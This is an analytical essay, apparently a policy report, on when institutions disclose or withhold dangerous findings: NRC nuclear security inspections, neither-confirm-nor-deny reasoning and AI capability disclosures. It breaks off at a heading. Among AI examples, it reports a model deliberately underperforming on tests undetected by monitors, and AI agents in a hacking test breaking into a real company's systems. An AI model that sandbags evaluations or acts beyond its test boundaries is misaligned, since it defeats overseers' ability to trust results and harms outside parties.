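The commissioners who run the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instructed staff to "make no information publicly available," according to an NRC inspection manual. The NRC's *Domestic Safeguards Oversight* dates the decision to March 2004, and the agency announced the change that August. Representative Ed Markey of Massachusetts, quoted in Democracy Now!'s *Nuclear Power Plant Safety Lapses No Longer Public* (2004), warned that the change would "further deepen public skepticism" of the commission.

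In a September press release from the NRC (2004), chairman Nils Diaz said the commissioners had deliberated for many months over how to balance openness against the risk of misuse. The agency would continue inspections but stop publishing the results, and it expected to use FOIA exemptions to deny requests for them. State officials and local police would still receive the information they needed.

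The NRC (2004) gave the most specific reason in October, when it answered a batch of critical letters. It wrote that terrorists could use even a color to "target the licensees found to have areas needing improvement." This is an argument for treating the finding as an existence secret, because a yellow mark suggests to an attacker which of several dozen plants to study first, even though it doesn't reveal the specific weakness.

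Tracy (2004), the agency's director of nuclear security, wrote to Public Citizen, a consumer group, that the information wasn't classified and that a requester who was refused it under FOIA could appeal and then go to court. He said the older colors would stay on the website because they were already public, and because their age and the repairs made since should reduce their value to an adversary. That is sensible, but it weakens the case for the blackout, because if repairs make an old finding fairly harmless, they should do much the same for a recent one.

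The commissioners had made it easier to withhold information of every kind. In 2002 the standard was whether release would give a terrorist a "clear and significant benefit," but from May 2004 it was enough that the information "could reasonably be expected to be useful." Reyes (2004), the agency's senior staff official, proposed rules for applying the new standard in *Withholding Sensitive Unclassified Information Concerning Nuclear Power Reactors from Public Disclosure*. He acknowledged that hiding what an attacker can find in a textbook makes the agency less open without stopping anyone, and that it is sometimes better to improve a plant's security on the assumption that attackers already know. When important safety equipment is out of service, he advised, the agency can wait to publish that information until the equipment is working again. He still proposed withholding information about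 security inspections.

All three commissioners approved his rules, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2004). Edward McGaffigan observed that no law required the agency to volunteer information that might help an adversary. Jeffrey Merrifield urged the staff to write documents so that they could release as much as possible.

The complete blackout lasted about two years. *NRC Increases the Amount of Security-Related Info Released* (Smith, 2006) reported that the agency would publish the cover letter of each security inspection report. The letter would state whether inspectors had found a problem and, if so, that the plant had promptly fixed it or taken steps to compensate for it, but not what the problem was.

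By 2008 the agency was also revealing whether a plant's findings were green or something worse. In *Options for Security Openness, Transparency, and Reactor Oversight Process Improvements*, Borchardt (2008), who then held Reyes's job, asked the commissioners to go further and publish the exact color, the general area of security involved, and whether the finding came from a mock attack. He proposed releasing information only if it disclosed no vulnerability, could not help anyone plan an attack, and concerned a problem the plant had already corrected or compensated for. He conceded that the secrecy had kept the public from taking any effective part in overseeing security. People living near the plants had complained that they learned about security only from the news or rumor.

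Campaigners wanted the NRC to disclose more. *Public Comment* (2008), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), accused the agency of "hiding behind 9/11." The Union of Concerned Scientists accepted that the attacks justified withholding some information, but argued that the secrecy protected bad operators. Investors watch the safety colors and have marked down companies whose plants did badly, which gives managers a reason to improve, so hiding the security colors removed that pressure. The group also pointed to confusion over what was sensitive. In 2007 the NRC sent plants five questions, which it published, about whether their guards were paying attention. Exelon made its whole response public, while the Tennessee Valley Authority's was withheld entirely, including the cover letter.

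A plant must immediately correct or compensate for any weakness the inspectors find. The group's best argument was that if the NRC still won't disclose the finding, it seems to concede that the compensatory measures do little and that only attackers' ignorance protects the public. This is persuasive about individual weaknesses but less so about whole plants. A site with three serious findings in two years may have repaired all three and still be badly run, and an attacker could reasonably guess that a fourth weakness exists. The industry's lobby, the Nuclear Energy Institute, thought the NRC was already open enough.

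UCS also suspected that the commissioners imposed the blackout because they were worried about bad press. Before 2001, mock attackers had often "destroyed" enough equipment to cause a meltdown, and the agency was about to resume full-scale exercises in late 2004. UCS had no direct evidence for its suspicion, but a regulator that is allowed to hide findings for security reasons can also hide them because they are embarrassing, and outsiders can't easily tell which it is doing.

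The NRC has since settled on a position between Borchardt's proposal and the blackout. In 2012 it announced that it would include security in its overall assessment of each plant again, which it said would give a more complete picture of performance. Its public table now marks a plant's security findings as either green or "greater-than-green," without distinguishing white from yellow or red. The agency says it withholds the details of the more serious findings to avoid informing possible adversaries about vulnerabilities.

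For 2025, NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 162 security inspections nationwide, at power plants and two fuel facilities, which produced 64 findings. None was above green, the lowest level, although two violations graded on a separate scale were above that scale's lowest level. Cybersecurity accounted for 41 of the 61 findings at power plants. Inspectors also ran 33 mock attacks and judged that defenders carried out their strategy effectively in 30, marginally in one and ineffectively in two. The public report doesn't name the plants that did badly, but a non-public enclosure gives Congress more detail.

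Every ineffective exercise from 2018 to 2025 resulted in a green finding, so a plant whose guards failed a mock attack may look the same on the public table as one with a minor paperwork lapse.

Nobody has publicly linked an attack on an American plant to the published colors, either before 2004 or since 2006. This is weak evidence that publishing them hasn't helped attackers, because such attacks are so rare that the record would probably look the same if it had. But the NRC, which has access to intelligence that its critics lack, has had two decades to return to a full blackout and has chosen not to.

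### Who is protected, who is exposed and who can check

| Practice | Who is protected | Who is exposed | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK duty to confirm or deny | Varies: asylum seekers, the armed forces, sometimes only the authority's reputation | Often the public, including the person asking | The Information Commissioner, then tribunals |
| US Navy policy | The ships, their crews and the American deterrent | The crews and the people of the port | The US government; a host country can only estimate |
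| NRC security findings | The plant and the people near it | The people near the plant | Congress and state officials; courts in a FOIA case; the public, roughly |

Of the three cases, the nuclear plants give the strongest argument for some secrecy, because it is meant to protect the same people a successful attack would harm. Those people might reasonably accept not knowing which door had a faulty lock, but they would have less reason to accept not knowing that their plant keeps failing inspections, since they could use that knowledge to press for better guards or a new operator. New Zealanders, by contrast, shared some of the benefits of American deterrence, but the US government decided how much risk they should run for it.

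How well secrecy is checked matters as much as how much is kept secret. A British tribunal can overrule an authority that misuses a neither-confirm-nor-deny response. Congress can compare the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) public totals with the details behind them, although congressional committees have limited time to do so. The Union of Concerned Scientists suggested a temporary panel of people with security clearances, including a reporter, a state official, and representatives of the industry and a public interest group. The panel would compare the secret and public versions of the NRC's reports and state whether the public version was fair. Such checks may soon matter more at nuclear plants, because after 2028 the NRC plans to stop running mock attacks itself and instead watch a single exercise that each plant conducts.

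An AI auditor could copy the NRC's practice of announcing that it found something and roughly how serious it was, while withholding the details. This is reasonably safe for the NRC because it can require a plant to repair a weakness, and shut the plant down if it doesn't, so it can wait for the repair before it publishes. Those conditions would be harder to copy, since a private auditor usually has no such power over a developer. It may know that a model is dangerous without knowing when, or whether, the developer will act, so it can't tell how long to wait before an announcement would be safe.

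## What a refusal to answer gives away

An auditor who can't tell when an announcement would be safe could refuse to answer any question about their findings. This hides a finding only if the auditor also refuses when they have found nothing. If they announce clean results, anyone who gets a refusal can infer that they found something.

### How much a listener learns from a refusal

Suppose everyone knows that ten of every hundred AI audits find a dangerous capability. The auditor always refuses to confirm or deny a finding. If it announces all ninety clean results, a refusal means there was a finding. If it refuses to answer about all hundred audits, a refusal leaves the listener's estimate of the chance of a finding at 10%. If it refuses for half of the clean audits, 45 clean audits and ten findings get the same reply, so the chance that a refusal conceals a finding is 10/55, or about 18%.

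These figures come from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Here f is the share of audits that produce a finding, and c is the share of clean audits that get a refusal. The chance of a finding after a refusal is f / (f + c(1 − f)), which is higher than f unless c is 1, meaning that every clean audit gets a refusal too.

| Share of clean audits that get a refusal | Chance of a finding, given a refusal |
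|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 11% |
| All | 10% |

If an auditor that refuses to answer whenever it finds a hazard also refuses for one clean audit in ten, a refusal leaves the listener with roughly even odds that a hazard exists, instead of certainty. Extending refusals to the last few clean audits barely changes the odds. Refusing at random is no substitute for a uniform reply rule, because an auditor that tossed a coin before each reply and answered truthfully on heads would reveal half of its findings, even though its refusals would be uninformative.

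British tribunals reached the same conclusion without using algebra. In a 2012 case that the ICO cites, the tribunal said that if authorities could not use NCND when they held no information, "there would be little point in it," because the reply would then amount to an admission that they held some. An authority can't avoid this by keeping its practice secret, because, as ICO's *Can we use this exemption to neither confirm nor deny* warns, people will notice over time if it refuses only when it has something.

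Even a uniform rule only stops the reply from adding to what listeners already believe. In the example, they put the chance of danger at 10%. If they had good reason to think that eight in ten models of a certain kind were dangerous, a refusal would leave their estimate at 80%. The rule therefore protects surprising findings much better than expected ones, and it becomes less useful as dangerous capabilities become common.

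The date an institution adopts the rule can also be a clue. An auditor that stops answering questions the week after it tests a striking new model gives people a reason to think a hazard is more likely. The Union of Concerned Scientists drew a similar conclusion when the NRC stopped publishing security findings shortly before full-scale mock attacks resumed. An auditor avoids this problem by adopting the rule before it has any results to hide.

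### Inference from conduct

People can also watch what the developer does. Suppose the auditor follows the uniform rule, but the developer delays 60% of releases with a finding and 10% of those without one, since ordinary bugs also cause delays. If ten of a hundred models have a finding, six of those ten come out late, along with nine of the other ninety. A delay therefore raises the probability of a finding from 10% to 6/15, or 40%, while an on-time release lowers it to 4/85, a little under 5%.

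Suppose the developer also starts hiring biosecurity specialists, and that this second clue is also six times as likely after a finding as after a clean audit. If the two clues were independent, together they would raise the estimate to 80%. They probably wouldn't be, because one management decision could cause both, so the estimate should be between 40% and 80%. The worry behind *Gardels v. CIA* applies to behavior too, and the ICO calls piecing together such fragments the mosaic effect.

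Someone asked the Greater London Authority whether the mayor, Sadiq Khan, had an official car and what it cost. The authority replied that, for his safety, it always neither confirmed nor denied such things. The Information Commissioner accepted that a yes or no could help an attacker. But the policy would do little against an attacker who watched how the mayor left his office.

AI developers have a harder problem, because the safeguards they promise at a capability threshold are often visible. Customers notice when a model starts refusing biology questions or when only approved users can get access, so adding these safeguards after an audit can reveal what it found. To behave the same way whatever an audit finds, a developer would have to break its promise or apply the safeguards to every model.

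Treating clean and dangerous models alike would hide the finding. In the example, developers would have to delay clean models as often as dangerous ones so that a delay didn't indicate danger. They would hold back 54 of the 90 clean models instead of nine, delaying 45 more harmless products to conceal ten findings. Adding the same safeguards to every model might be less of a burden, and it has some value of its own if auditors sometimes miss hazards.

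### Why good news tends to come out

Under a uniform rule, people with good news are supposed to keep quiet about it. Two papers from 1981 explain why they often won't. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with closed boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most a hundred, and they know the seller has counted. The seller may be vague but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples later and hold him to a guarantee. If he says "at least six," they conclude the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. His best policy is to state the true number, even when it is low.

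Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result with a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that any withheld information is very unfavorable. The salesman therefore does best to reveal everything that matters.

Economists call this process *unravelling*, a name that makes more sense with many speakers than with one. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of lecture notes by Kevin Smith of Stanford, uses the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those with 3.8 or more reveal their grades, the rest average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by revealing theirs. Once they do, the silent students average 2.45, and those above 2.45 do the same. This continues until only a student with the worst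 possible grade has nothing to gain from revealing it.

When an audit has only two possible outcomes, the auditor can't conceal the results by refusing to answer questions. Developers with clean results publish them, so readers can infer in a single step that every other developer has a finding (the first row of the table).

The argument assumes that speakers want to look good, that listeners can check a claim and know the speaker has the information, and that speaking does the speaker no harm. If speaking does a little harm, a few people stay silent. By the formula in Smith's notes, students with grades below 2.2 would keep quiet if revealing a grade hurt them as much as losing a tenth of a grade point. Speaking could harm a developer if making a clean result believable meant describing the test in enough detail to help competitors.

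Real listeners are also less suspicious than Grossman's buyers. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which people played the game. Players with private information disclosed it when it was favorable and withheld it when it wasn't, and many of the players on the other side were not skeptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. A foreign intelligence service gets plenty of practice at interpreting silence, but most of the public gets very little, so a selective refusal meant as a safeguard may mislead the public while revealing to the service what it wanted to know.

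### When listeners don't know whether anyone ran a test

In Grossman's example, buyers knew that the seller had counted the apples. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers might withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt the company's future earnings. According to Smith, one of his answers is that investors can't be sure the manager has any information, and a manager who has none can't prove it. When a manager says nothing, investors don't know whether he is hiding bad news or has no news. They value the company somewhere between those two cases, which is higher than they would value it if they knew the bad news, so a manager with bad news stays silent. The more likely it is that a manager has no information, the more bad news other managers can hide.

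Suppose AI developers test half of their models and publish only the clean results, and nobody outside knows which models they tested. Among a hundred models, the public hears about 45 clean ones. The other 55 are fifty untested models, five of them dangerous, and five tested models with a finding. The chance that a model is dangerous, given silence, is therefore 10/55, or about 18%. This is the same as when the auditor refused to answer about half of the clean audits, because in both cases the public hears nothing about half of the harmless models. The chance that the developer is withholding a finding is half that, about 9%.

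If developers tested nine models in ten, a model whose developer stayed silent would be dangerous 53% of the time, and if they tested every model, it would always be dangerous. Dye's exception therefore gives little help to a large developer that everyone knows tests its main models, unless the developer follows a uniform rule. The exception helps most where testing is patchy and nobody announces it. An auditor relying on it would have to hide that it had tested the model, and so keep its client list secret as well as its results.

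The exception also rewards some bad behavior. A developer that has found a hazard benefits when other companies are careless about testing, because their silence makes its own less revealing. It also has reason to be vague about its testing program. Outsiders would have no way to tell a company that found a danger and hid it from one that never looked.

Silence can leave a test's result in doubt even when everyone knows the test took place. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose product tests are occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces good results and says nothing about bad ones, so buyers can't tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. AI tests are often inconclusive, because a weak performance may mean that the model lacks a skill or that the tester failed to draw it out. A developer could plausibly say nothing for months on these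 grounds.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) builds Dye's kind of doubt into a mathematical model of AI laboratories. A laboratory with solid evidence of a dangerous capability can publish a warning, which helps outsiders defend themselves, or keep quiet. A laboratory without such evidence can only keep quiet, so a rival that hears nothing can't tell the two apart. The motive for silence differs from the apple seller's because a warning also suggests to the rival that the laboratory has made progress, and the rival may speed up its own research in response.

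Laboratories with a bigger lead lose more when that happens, so in Ding's model they withhold their findings more often. Published warnings then come disproportionately from laboratories with smaller leads, and someone who judged the field's progress by those warnings would underestimate it. This result holds only if the rival has a realistic chance of catching up. If the lead were insurmountable, news of it might discourage the rival, and the leading laboratory would have less reason to hide it.

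### Advertisers, rumors and insiders

A developer with a clean audit has a reason to advertise it, because customers and regulators would like to know. One developer doing so does almost no harm. Even if nine of the ninety clean developers advertise, the chance that a refusal from any other developer conceals a finding rises only from 10% to 11%. But each advertisement makes the remaining refusals look slightly more suspicious, which gives the next clean developer a stronger reason to advertise. The uniform rule therefore starts to fail slowly and could then fail quickly.

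*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) contains a small game with the same structure. An attacker faces a defender who may be strong or weak, and an AI system that knows the defender's strength can reveal it publicly. Revealing that the defender is strong deters the attack. If the system stayed silent, the attacker would assume the defender was weak and launch a major attack, cutting the strong defender's payoff from 3 to 0. The system therefore reveals when a defender is strong, so its silence exposes the weak ones. The remedy is to commit in advance to revealing nothing.

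For audits, that would mean the developer signs a contract before testing begins, agreeing not to publish the result either way. A developer that doesn't know how its model will do might accept this as insurance. One that is confident of a clean result would rather hire an auditor who lets it advertise, so people could draw conclusions from the choice of auditor. A single auditor probably can't solve this. Most auditors would have to insist on the same clause, or a government would have to require it.

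False rumors are harder to leave unanswered, because the damage from silence is immediate. If a report falsely claims that a new model can design a biological weapon, the developer might truthfully deny it. A month later, another report claims that the model can break into power stations, which is true, and the developer declines to comment. Reporters will compare the two responses. A British tribunal said in 2010, in a case the ICO quotes, that a denial now lets a later requester "draw the obvious conclusion" when no denial follows. A developer that denies every false rumor in effect announces its clean results, so the first row of the table applies to it.

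The same problem can involve more than one company. According to Wisevoter's *Scott Aaronson Says AI Labs Hold Crypto Breakthroughs* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in late November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were probably holding back advances in cryptography that neither had confirmed. If either company had truthfully denied this, suspicion would have shifted to the other.

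Correcting an exaggeration is risky too. Jung and Kwon (1988), who extended Dye's argument in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, consider what happens when investors hear bad news from another source. A manager who had been hiding moderately bad news may now release it to show that things are not as bad as people fear, but doing so reveals that he had it all along. A developer that answered the power station story by saying that its model had completed only some of the steps would likewise reveal that it had known this all along.

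A developer can still deny some things safely if it decides beforehand which topics it won't discuss. It could announce that it never comments on what its models can do in biology or cyberattacks, but will answer questions about outages, layoffs and stolen data. Denying a theft then reveals nothing about capabilities. The ICO recommends this kind of policy, and it works as long as the developer makes no exceptions, even to deny a false biology rumor that is costing it a lot of money.

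The rule also works only if the people who know the answer keep quiet. Suppose a hundred employees, testers and officials know about a finding, and each independently has a 1% chance of talking. The chance that at least one talks is about 63%. An employee who would expose a false denial may tolerate an NCND response, though perhaps not if she thinks the public is in danger.

A leak reveals less when people often make similar claims falsely. If an insider speaks up in 20% of cases with a finding, and someone invents a similar story in 1% of cases without one, a leak raises the chance of a finding from 10% to 69%. If people invent such stories in 10% of cases without a finding, the chance rises only to 18%. An institution with a uniform rule may therefore benefit from unreliable rumors, as long as its own people don't supply proof.

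Some insiders give things away while trying to be discreet. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, describes how Charles Hoskinson, one of many cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed on an unpublished result, posted a hash of the paper's title. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Because nobody can run the computation backward, Hoskinson could later prove that he had known the title without revealing it when he posted the hash. But anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. Michael DeBono used two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to try plausible titles until one matched.

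Hoskinson's post confirmed that a secret paper existed, and the paper's title disclosed the main result. A company with a uniform rule against commenting could not have responded to repair the damage, and it would also have had to stay silent if he had made the story up.

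## What is now disclosed about dangerous capabilities in AI models

Large AI developers usually announce when one of their models reaches a capability threshold, but withhold the details that an attacker could use. They therefore do not follow a uniform reply rule, which would require giving the same answer whether or not a model had a dangerous capability. Governments that test the same models publish much less.

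### OpenAI's announcements about Astra

OpenAI grades dangerous capabilities as High or Critical under its Preparedness Framework. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal.

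OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) came out on August 7, the day after the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI wrote that the public and security specialists should know about a possible shift in capabilities. It announced this suspicion before it had finished its tests and almost four weeks before release.

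OpenAI confirmed the suspicion on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). It wrote that it now believed Astra "meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold," the first model it had placed at that level. Astra had broken out of a hardened web browser and run commands on the computer underneath. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and it would initially limit the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

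Two days later the company released the model along with a system card, the safety document that developers publish at a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company's experts ran the browser test. They supervised Astra for safety but could not give it ideas. Astra broke into one version of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this version lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours.

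OpenAI withheld the product names, their detailed configurations and how the attacks worked, because some systems might still be unpatched. It had already reported the flaws to the software's maintainers. In 2004, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) advised a similar approach to broken safety equipment.

The redaction still left a clue. In the September 1 statement, OpenAI said that Astra had found and used two previously unknown flaws during a test built from twenty recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI was still reporting the two flaws to the maintainers, and a reader could guess from the description of the test where to look for them. That probably helped attackers very little, since they already assume that browsers have undiscovered flaws, but it is the kind of clue the NRC feared when it stopped publishing colors.

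Publishing test results, and not only Astra's Critical rating, also let outsiders question that rating. Irregular, a security company brought in by OpenAI, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This seems at odds with the Critical rating, whose threshold is defined by attacks on hardened targets. The two sets of testers may have meant different things by "hardened," or given Astra different amounts of time and help.

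OpenAI also disclosed a weakness in its own checks. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, when testers pushed Astra to try, it could deliberately do badly on tests without the company's monitors noticing. The company had not seen it do this unprompted, but the result gives outsiders a reason to be a little less confident in any test result that finds no danger in a model of this kind.

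AI developers may benefit from announcing that their models are dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* describes two companies trying to persuade investors that they are growing fast and governments that they are careful. A Critical rating serves both purposes, because a model that can break into a browser is also impressive at programming. Grossman's apple seller, by contrast, gains nothing by admitting that a box is empty. OpenAI's openness about Astra is therefore weak evidence that it would announce a finding that could only hurt it.

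### Biological findings

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known kind of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-class specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new kind.

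On September 1, 2026, the same day as OpenAI's statement, Anthropic applied both thresholds in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities, though it said it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes the threshold. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2.

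The scores behind the CB-1 decision are public. On two long tasks about obtaining a dangerous virus, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. On a test of practical virology it scored 0.58, compared with an expert average of 0.22. In a test of designing DNA to get past screening by companies that make DNA to order, it met all five criteria for only one of ten pathogens.

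Specialists also tried to plan catastrophes with a version of the model that had its safeguards removed. The biologists gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4, the score for saving an expert meaningful time. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third rated it zero. Reviewers noticed guessed dose figures and errors of scale. Anthropic published the ratings and the general kinds of mistake, but not the scenarios or the plans. It did name the crop disease that teams were trying to stop in a defensive exercise.

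A reader who wants a biological weapon learns from the card that the underlying model might help, that the public version has filters meant to prevent this, and that an amateur will have trouble spotting the model's errors, but gets no protocol.

These findings are less definite than they sound. OpenAI rates Astra High in biology, one level below Critical, and calls that rating precautionary. Astra passed the company's marker on three of four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. On 322 virology questions, it scored 56%, or 63% if every refusal counts as a correct answer. The marker, based on strong human experts, was 31%. OpenAI reports the higher score to avoid underestimating the model.

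The public learns less from a precautionary rating than from a firm one. Anthropic treats its newer models as CB-1 partly because they are generally more capable than earlier models it already treated that way, so the rating is little evidence of what its testers found in any particular model. The company adds that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place. This is a little like a uniform reply rule in which the standard answer is "assume yes." The purpose is honest, since more testing wouldn't change the safeguards, but the public may never learn whether the model had actually crossed the threshold.

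The CB-2 judgment matters more because it is still negative and could change. When Anthropic released the earlier Mythos 5 in June, it called its CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR, an outside group, has since reviewed the public evidence for the Mythos 5.1 decision and pointed out how much the decision depends on tests run by people, which are harder for others to repeat than automated tests.

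Developers also publish results when their tests find no added danger. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a fairly small programming model that anyone can download. Meta compared it with three other downloadable models and found no additional catastrophic risk. Meta's model solved 10 of 40 professional hacking puzzles, while the others solved between 7 and 11, and none of the four fully broke into any of ten practice machines. Meta acknowledged that it had not tried retraining the model for harmful purposes, which a determined user could do. Reports like this one would make unexplained silence from another large developer look suspicious.

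### The STREAM reporting standard

A published finding is only useful if readers can judge the tests behind it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting such tests after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) for chemical and biological capabilities, and addresses how clearly a developer describes a test, not how good the test is.

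Under the checklist, a developer should explain which threat a test is relevant to and what score would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and give an example question with an answer. The developer should also report how many questions there were, how it graded the answers, which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were on, and how it tried to get the model's best performance. Scores should come with a measure of uncertainty and either a comparison with human experts or an explanation of why there is none.

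Under the last part of the checklist, developers should state what they concluded about the model's capabilities or risk and connect this to the evidence. They should also describe what result would have proved them wrong, how long they had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement about what the results meant. Companies would probably be most reluctant to publish these disagreements, but they would help an outsider more than a more precise score.

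McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave hazardous details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that third party. They mention "attention hazards" as well as information hazards, so they had considered that merely pointing out a danger can do harm. They still ask developers to publish the overall conclusion, so under the standard the existence of a finding is normally public.

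A developer may use a third-party statement whenever it reasonably believes that revealing something would not be in the public interest, even for items where the standard doesn't suggest one. A developer could try to use such a statement in place of the conclusion itself, but readers would see the statement and know that the developer had left something out.

### Redactions and unreleased models

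Some published documents already hide even the subject of what they redact. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released in February 2026, assesses the dangers of all the company's models together. Its table of contents lists appendix 7.7 as "[Appendix redacted]," and a footnote attributes the redaction to public safety. The appendix is only barely a shallow secret in Pozen's sense, because readers know it exists, but without a title they can't tell whether it concerns weapons, theft of the model or something else.

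METR, an outside reviewer, assessed the report's section on automated research using a version that included five passages missing from the public one. It tried to mark each place where nonpublic evidence had affected its conclusions. This arrangement resembles the panel that the Union of Concerned Scientists wanted for nuclear plants, except that the company being checked supplied the documents.

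Developers disclose less about models they have not released, since a system card normally comes out with the product. They sometimes admit that such models exist. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had revealed a model more capable than Mythos 5, then its best public model. Anthropic called it only "Model 2" in a 186-page risk report.

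OpenAI admitted to having an unreleased model after its AI agents, during a hacking test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. According to Fortune (2026), the break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased model, which OpenAI has not publicly named and has since deactivated. People learned that a model in OpenAI's possession could attack a real company only because it had done so. If the agents had stayed inside the test, OpenAI could have said nothing about the unreleased model.

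### What government testers publish

Britain's AI Security Institute publishes some of its results and withholds proprietary and national-security information. In May 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it reported tests of five publicly available models, which it identified only by color. It found that several had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology. The public could learn that models already in ordinary use had these capabilities, but customers couldn't tell which company to avoid. The NRC does nearly the reverse when it names a plant without specifying its weakness.

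The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2024, under an earlier name, it and the British institute published results of pre-release tests on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In June 2026, Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Trump administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented a new executive order.

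The pause also covers models with no dangerous findings, so it hides individual findings fairly well. But like the NRC's 2004 blackout, it began at a suspicious time, just as officials were setting up a more thorough review system.

### The unpublished testing framework

The June order set up a voluntary review of advanced models during the 30 days before release. Officials finished the rules in the summer but did not publish them. The Next Web reported that the government had classified the benchmarks it uses to measure hacking ability and the threshold that determines which models the review covers. Officials tell developers the threshold "as appropriate." The framework was not classified, but an official said this didn't mean they would "broadcast" it to everyone.

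Some details of the White House's unpublished framework for testing AI models have leaked. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, excludes models that anyone can download, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art." Semafor reported that companies that were not in the briefings might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. The administration planned a public event to promote the framework while keeping it private. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found in September that it was still unpublished.

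*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, requested the framework under FOIA on August 7 and went to court. It also requested records identifying the government's "trusted partners" and the legal authority for the reviews. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials had declined to hand over the key documents, despite a September agreement.

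The government refused to release the records, but this was not a Glomar response because it supplied a Vaughn index, as Phillippi had once asked the CIA to do. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes an index of 30 records totaling 60 pages, all withheld in full. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models," dated July 31, 2026, but the public does not know what its rules require.

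The government cited Exemptions 1, 3 and 5 for that document. Exemption 1 covers classified information, so citing it seems inconsistent with the earlier statement that the framework was not classified. Officials may have classified the framework later, or it may contain the classified threshold. A judge could settle the question by reading the document, which is seven pages long.

Nobody in this lawsuit asked what the reviewers found in a particular model. If someone did, an agency could plausibly give a Glomar response. It has classified the threshold for coverage, so it could argue that confirming a review of a named model would help an adversary work out the threshold.

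### Models held back without notice

In early December, during a dispute over weaknesses that AI companies had found in encryption, an Axios column suggested that the government was already concealing more than its rules. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. VandeHei wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" and keeps this quiet for reasons that are not entirely clear. He called the arrangement something like "a secret regulatory regime," though he thought it smart and proactive.

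VandeHei did not name the models, say what the testers had found or identify his sources, so the claim needs more support. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on December 8 that the NSA disputed related reports that it had asked companies to pause their codebreaking research. That denial doesn't settle whether officials blocked any models.

At least one government restriction became public before a launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, citing an unnamed source, that in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described the limited rollout in a memo, and reporters found out within the day. This suggests that such requests are hard to hide once a company has to tell its staff.

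If VandeHei is right, though, several others stayed hidden, and the public would not know that those models existed, that testers had found something wrong with them, or that officials had intervened. That would be the closest current practice comes to hiding that a dangerous capability had been found, and it would be a deep secret rather than a refusal to answer.

### Whether the law lets a developer hide a finding

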